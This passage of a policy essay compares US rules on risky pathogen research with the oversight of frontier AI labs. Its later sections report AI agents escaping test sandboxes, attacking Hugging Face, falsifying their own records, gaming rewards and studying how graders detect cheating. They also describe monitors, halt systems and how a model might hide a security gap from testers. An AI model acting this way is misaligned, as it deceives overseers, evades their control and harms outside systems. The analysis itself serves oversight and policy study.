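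Much of the dispute concerns an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics said the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework should have covered the project, but NIH concluded that neither did. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the bat viruses altered in the US-funded studies were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, so those experiments are an unlikely source of the pandemic. The grant is better evidence of a weakness in the review process, because NIH decided whether a project it funded needed outside scrutiny.

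Suspicion about Wuhan influenced policy anyway. Science reported that the pandemic and the US-funded studies had spurred the stricter rules of 2024. A year later, President Trump's order on the subject said that COVID-19 had "revealed the risk of such practices", as if research were known to have caused it. But even a one-in-four chance that research had started a pandemic that killed millions would be a strong reason to review similar work more carefully, though not necessarily to ban it.

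### A policy that never took effect

The Biden administration published a policy to replace the earlier rules in May 2024 and gave institutions a year to prepare. The new policy brought all select agents under dual-use review and required stricter review of enhanced pandemic pathogens. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had supported the 2014 pause, gave it an A minus but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. NIH and other funders would still have decided which proposals needed the strictest review.

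The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which called for a new policy within 120 days. Until then, agencies were to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States and stop funding it in countries of concern, such as China.

NIH suspended 40 projects in July 2025. Britschgi reports that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public and almost none on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic, accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report the dangerous projects they managed. Nobody has proved this, but NIH will have trouble refuting it because it relies on grant managers to identify their own riskiest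 grants.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 28, 2026, almost 11 months late. It applies to universities and companies with federal life-science funding and to the government's own laboratories.

Its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research has two parts. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and it must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are:

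- making a germ or toxin more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine's effect against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it survive or spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct germ

The policy divides research into four groups:

| Research | Federal funding |
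|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that could potentially have one of the seven outcomes and cause serious harm | Allowed only after review to ensure that it does not meet the definition above |
| Life-science research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's oversight |

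A proposal in the second group goes through several steps:

1. The lead scientist assesses the proposal and certifies the result in writing.
2. A committee at the scientist's institution, with at least five qualified members who have no conflicts of interest, helps analyze the risks and benefits and plan precautions.
3. The funding agency checks the proposal and sends it to a single review body for the whole government.
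4. That body makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the work.

The funding agencies set up the new review body, its members include government officials, and it only makes recommendations, although the policy calls it an "independent third-party review body". It is still more independent than the old arrangement in one useful respect, because each year it may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared to be outside the rules. If it uses this power, somebody other than the funder will check for missed projects like the ones Ebright alleged.

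### Defense work, penalties and AI

The policy has no general exemption for biodefense. It does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures against bioterrorism and biological weapons, and under it, reviewers should weigh the possible benefits of such products against the danger. An agency can request a faster review, normally within 30 days, if it believes the benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds to a declared emergency or is "critical to national security".

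This makes the review faster but doesn't waive it. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised NIH on the new rules until August 2025, told Britschgi that officials had argued over whether agencies could bypass the whole process on national security grounds. On paper, those who opposed a bypass seem to have largely won.

But it is still unclear how threat-assessment research would be treated. Jefferson, for example, was a secret 2001 plan to recreate a modified anthrax strain. Officials today could call such a project prohibited, because it might produce a germ that defeats a vaccine, or permitted, because it tests a countermeasure. The review body must publish its recommendations every year but may leave out anything that could compromise national security, so outsiders might never learn which interpretation officials chose.

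Violators can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's. If a project unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognize or report the problem can lead to penalties.

Institutions without federal funding face no such rules. The policy only encourages them to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research would require legislation. A private company could therefore carry out an experiment that the government refuses to fund, unless the select-agent rules or another law prevented it.

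The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes making the agent. A study like Microsoft's test of DNA screening would therefore be allowed. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor advances that combine AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the policy does not call for banning AI in hazardous biological projects.

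Drawing the line here makes sense for accidents, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. It works less well for theft, because a thief could copy the design of a dangerous virus more easily than the virus itself.

The agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects NIH had already flagged would stay paused until both were in place. Those deadlines fell in October and November, but neither the body nor NIH's guidance seems to have been announced by early December.

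### Too broad or too weak?

Many scientists thought the policy went too far. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. Gigi Gronvall, who had argued that the 1977 influenza was a poor reason to oppose gain-of-function work, said the policy was intended to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research.

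Lipsitch, who favors tighter controls, worried instead about how officials would carry out the policy. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that it could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on what they did.

The policy's text supports his concern. A routine study of drug resistance might meet the first part of the definition, so whether the policy covers it may depend largely on what counts as a significant negative consequence. The policy's examples range from a surge in hospital admissions to lost trade in a farm product. Cautious universities may abandon useful work to avoid a five-year funding ban, and a permissive agency could decide that almost no research reaches the threshold.

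The new review body can only advise, and other critics wanted one with real power over the funders. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, which he had introduced before the policy appeared, would create a board within the executive branch to vote on whether an agency may fund a high-risk project. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes the consultant Brenna Doran, a skeptic of the new body, who asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

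A national board also has limited reach. *Beyond Fauci* (Patnaik, 2026) introduces an analysis by Nishant Sirohi, who argues that research crosses borders while its oversight remains national and fragmented. The US policy can block American funding for a risky experiment abroad, but it can't stop another government from funding the same work.

### Should the agency that pays also judge the risk?

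An agency that funds an experiment usually understands it better than an outsider does. Wolinetz told senators in 2024 that the American system, though imperfect, was arguably the most rigorous in the world. An independent board could have its own bias, because people would blame it for an accident it allowed but would seldom notice a vaccine it prevented.

By the time the funder judges a project's danger, it has already decided the project is worth paying for, and finding a serious problem may embarrass the staff who chose it. The funder can also avoid outside review by deciding that the rules don't cover its projects. A separate reviewer seems most useful for deciding whether the rules apply, because that decision requires less specialized knowledge than designing the experiment and can exempt a project from every later check.

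The United States faced a similar conflict over nuclear power. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian reactors and regulated their safety. In the early 1970s, hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of its own experts doubted the safety rules it was defending. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Its regulatory work went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while reactor development and nuclear weapons went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

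The split removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it did not immediately create a tough regulator. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulators. Many of them had come from the Atomic Energy Commission and still worked the same way.

The weapons program is a closer parallel to biodefense, but the split changed much less there. The Department of Energy still judged the safety of most of its own weapons plants. In 1988, after years of safety and contamination problems, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee them. Like the new biological review body, the board can only make recommendations, but the secretary of energy must publicly accept or reject each one. The 2026 policy requires the biological review body to publish its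 recommendations, subject to the secrecy exceptions, but does not require an agency to explain publicly why it rejected one.

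## What oversight does defensive AI have, and what does it lack?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a dangerous test is worth running. They also build the containment, choose which outsiders may inspect it and usually decide what to tell the public when it fails. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their own rules considerably since July, but few outsiders can check whether the companies follow them. How much AI developers can learn from laboratories that handle germs depends partly on how similar a model is to a germ.

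### Where models differ from germs

Thieves can copy both AI models and germs, and both can escape through gaps that their keepers overlooked. A model is harder to steal because the file for a leading model is very large, while a useful trace of anthrax fits on a swab. A developer can therefore slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves its machines, and Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. But a limit on large transfers alone would not have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents only needed to send commands.

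Developers can also replay an accident, which no laboratory can do. Nobody settled how smallpox reached Janet Parker, because nobody could rerun the virus's escape from Bedson's laboratory. Anthropic could replay its models' worst decisions many times. Replays are more useful for measuring how often a model does something than for explaining why, and the model may recognize a replay as a test. The original records may also be false, since some of OpenAI's agents had tampered with theirs. But a company that keeps good records should still learn far more from an accident than a laboratory can.

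The most troublesome difference between a frontier model and a pathogen such as anthrax is that the model can reason about the people and systems guarding it. OpenAI's agents, for example, studied how a grader might catch them cheating. A frontier model is therefore both the material under study and a possible insider threat, so its developer has to vet the model as well as the staff. Because a model has no criminal record to check, the developer has to rely mostly on how it behaves in tests.

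Models also change much faster than germs. American laboratories that handle anthrax renew their registration every three years, which is reasonable because anthrax changes slowly. The best models of 2023 failed tests of whether they could survive without help, but by 2026 models were breaking into companies' computer systems. AI inspections held every three years could have missed that change entirely.

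### Laboratory controls and their AI counterparts

| Control | What exists for AI | Who runs it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Offline training, blocked network traffic, restricted access to model files | Each developer | Partly: California makes large developers publish their security practices and follow them |
| Vetting | Account checks on security customers, behavior tests on models | Each developer | No |
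| Fewer sites | No limit on sites, but some isolation requirements for outside testers | Each developer | Only by private agreement |
| Prior review | Safety reviews before a model moves to wider use | Each developer | No outside approval needed |
| Incident reports | Reports to California and the European Union | Governments | Yes, for a narrow set of incidents |
| Outside investigation | Reviews by METR and a few similar groups | Groups that the developer invites | No |

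The evidence from biology was strongest for using fewer sites, and AI has almost nothing comparable. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July all happened in tests built by an outside company. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, Meta's model also reached the internet because an independent testing company made a configuration mistake. Each additional organization that builds its own test environment adds another chance that a connection will be left open.

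Bringing many evaluators to a few well-built sites would be a better way to fix this than cutting the number of evaluators, since different evaluators notice different problems. However, the evaluators would lose some independence if the AI companies owned those sites.

### Anthropic's rules for its testers

Anthropic had spent much of the spring on a company-wide security effort, which it began in April partly because it thought Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features, and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model files. Anthropic later admitted that this work had missed evaluations, especially outside companies' evaluations. It had protected its models against theft but paid less attention to where it sent them, much as select-agent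 inspectors had checked locks more carefully than laboratory procedures.

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk training exercises for several weeks, and some of those were still on hold at the end of August. It then asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

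- Seal the test environment off from the internet by default, and check the seal before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out first, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Tell it to stop and report if it finds one.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are allowed.
- Run a live monitor that knows these limits, alerts a person and ends the test if the model crosses them.

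These practices closely match the causes of the incidents, and most are easy to adopt. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction stays clear if someone misconfigures the network, whereas the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

When a test needs the internet, as the British institute thought its own did, Anthropic works with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. The August practices did not cover organizations that use Mythos 5 for defensive work, although they also run it without hacking safeguards. Anthropic said it was still writing rules for them.

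Anthropic can enforce its practices by refusing to supply a model. This gives it power over careless testers, but it also makes testers depend on the company whose products they are judging. If a tester suspects that Anthropic has broken the rules, no regulator is responsible for settling the matter.

Anthropic also tried to address the causes of the behavior. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating. This review did not prevent the later incidents, but Anthropic suspects they would have been worse without it. The behavior of the model it deliberately trained to cheat supports that suspicion.

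### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

OpenAI applied some of its new rules within weeks of announcing them. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It acted partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because it had concluded on August 7 that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the highest category of hacking ability in its safety rules.

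Until then OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. The new system works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces.
2. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The more serious the concern, the more computing power the investigation gets.
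3. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system picks up worrying activity.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they should pause the run.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. That is a substantial amount, and a company that is behind its competitors will be tempted to save it by monitoring less.

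On September 20, an agent doing a web search task in training was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter for domain name lookups and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert. Under OpenAI's August rule, staff should apparently have stopped the run about two hours earlier.

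OpenAI had a safety case for this training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this type of structured argument to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's case relied on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it therefore stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted until October 1.

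OpenAI could tell that its reason for continuing no longer held because it had stated what it was relying on, which is a good argument for writing safety cases. If the assumption that agents could not communicate had been written down, the on-call staff who let a run continue in June might also have given different advice.

But OpenAI both wrote and judged this safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes models harder to predict than an aircraft or a reactor. For now, preparing a safety case is a useful discipline for the developer, but it gives outsiders only weak evidence of safety.

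OpenAI described its full system on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a model now passes through three stages: research, use by staff, and release. In research it stays offline, because OpenAI does not believe that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. A system called Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works centrally, so it doesn't depend on a researcher's own program having a stop function. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research stop producing output.

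Control Room should fix the problem that made September's shutdown slow. It would not have prevented the mistake in June, when people could have stopped a run but decided not to. It also would not have helped while the agents were attacking Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

The second stage, use by staff, gets too little attention. Before the public can use a model, employees use it outside its containment, where it may have access to the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It requires a safety review first and continues to monitor everything the model does. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal safety advisory group may check these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Board members are more detached than the researchers who built the model, but this still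 resembles the arrangement at NIH, where the organization that wanted the work done also decided whether it was too dangerous.

OpenAI also uses its strongest models to attack its own containment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate across tasks that were meant to be separate. Weaker models might have missed these gaps, and OpenAI could repair them before a less cooperative model used them.

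A model with the goal of escaping later could report nine security gaps and omit the tenth. The FBI took a similar risk when it asked Bruce Ivins, who later became a suspect, to analyze the anthrax from the letters. OpenAI could check for omissions by planting gaps and counting how many the model reports. Even if the model reported all 20 planted gaps, its true failure rate could be as high as 15 percent under the 3/*N* rule. It could also recognize the planted gaps and report those while omitting a real one. Using several different models would help, as long as they didn't share a fault.

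### The terms of an outside investigation

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August studying the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks companies should bring in independent researchers while their own investigations are still going on, and it called this visit an excellent precedent. METR's account of the terms shows how much the visit depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

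OpenAI chose the period that METR could study, June 26 to July 13. The study did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report and limited it to 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, while METR's confidential version had more than 100. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

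METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

Some critics objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation without allowing a fully independent one. They wanted something closer to the National Transportation Safety Board, the U.S. agency that investigates plane crashes. The board can subpoena evidence. Airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts who help establish the facts, but they don't write the analysis or edit the report.

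METR's report was better than these terms suggest. METR disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents had attacked, and stated that OpenAI had not removed anything important to METR's conclusions without disclosing it. METR had planned to stay for two days, but after it questioned how OpenAI had assembled the records and pointed out what was missing, the company invited it back twice and gave it more records.

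The critics are right about the scope, though, because METR could study what the agents did but not how OpenAI's managers had responded to the warnings in May and June. Almost everything the public knows about those decisions comes from OpenAI. At Dugway, Army investigators did examine the managers, and some of their most useful findings were about leaders who had played down earlier mishaps. But they were investigating their own service, so AI isn't the only field where such reports come from an interested party.

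METR has also reviewed Anthropic's work. Early in 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and gave METR non-public material to check the argument. METR (2026) concluded in May, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It published its original review and an updated one, with an explanation of how they differed. An invited reviewer can evidently disagree in public, but Opus 4.6 had been available since February, and nothing obliged Anthropic to act on the review. In August, Anthropic said it was also planning an independent review, with METR, of its hacking incidents.

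METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader review, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says the companies gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier reviews. It examined the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents run inside a company without permission, and expected them to become substantially harder to stop within months. METR wants outside groups to assess every developer's internal use of AI periodically, which would be a clear improvement on investigations that begin after an accident.

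OpenAI took a step toward outside oversight on November 16, when it announced a pilot program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Staff from four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

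In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of this. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but praised the choice of organizations and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. Both points seem right. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so it can at least tell the public if its access proves too narrow.

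OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Software researchers give maintainers similar time because attackers could use an unrepaired flaw. That reason is much weaker when the finding is that managers ignored a warning, because publishing it doesn't help anyone break in.

### What the law reaches

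The main American law is California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. TensorFeed explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Those developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

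Its rules on incidents are narrower. A developer normally has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. There are four kinds:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's files, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
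- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the last kind could apply. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their records, and their test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But lawyers could dispute whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI or just an automated scorer, and how much this raised the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's four incidents probably fall outside the definition because its models broke into other organizations without trying to deceive Anthropic.

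A laboratory that handles anthrax must report a needlestick even if nobody falls ill. A similar rule for AI would require a report whenever an agent left its containment, whether or not it did any harm. The rule would have covered what OpenAI saw in May and June, before the attack. It would produce many reports of trivial events, as the select-agent program does, but those reports can show when a type of accident is becoming more common.

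New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's approach but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. But the act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The July attack involved an unreleased research model, which the exemption might cover, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

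OpenAI also reads these laws narrowly. Its governance framework applies the required risk processes to released models, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. This exception could turn out to be important, because what happened in July can fairly be described as getting around oversight.

| Law or inquiry | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach internal tests? | Does it reach outside evaluators? |
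|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Partly, through internal-use assessments and a few kinds of incident | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Partly, much as in California | No |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Mostly not before a model goes on the market | No, unless they also supply the model |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Under way | Yes, if they bear on unfair or deceptive practices | It can demand their records |

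The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. The FTC can compel answers to questions that OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation. However, it is looking for violations of consumer protection law, and a company can recklessly endanger a third party's server during a test without misleading its customers.

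Congress has not yet filled these gaps. In August, lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to impose security requirements on developers, strengthen public institutions that test models before release, and support independent assessments. The Next Web reported in October that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would have let evaluators work without a license. Under that draft, an evaluator that left a test open to the internet could lose a developer's business, but there would be no license to revoke.
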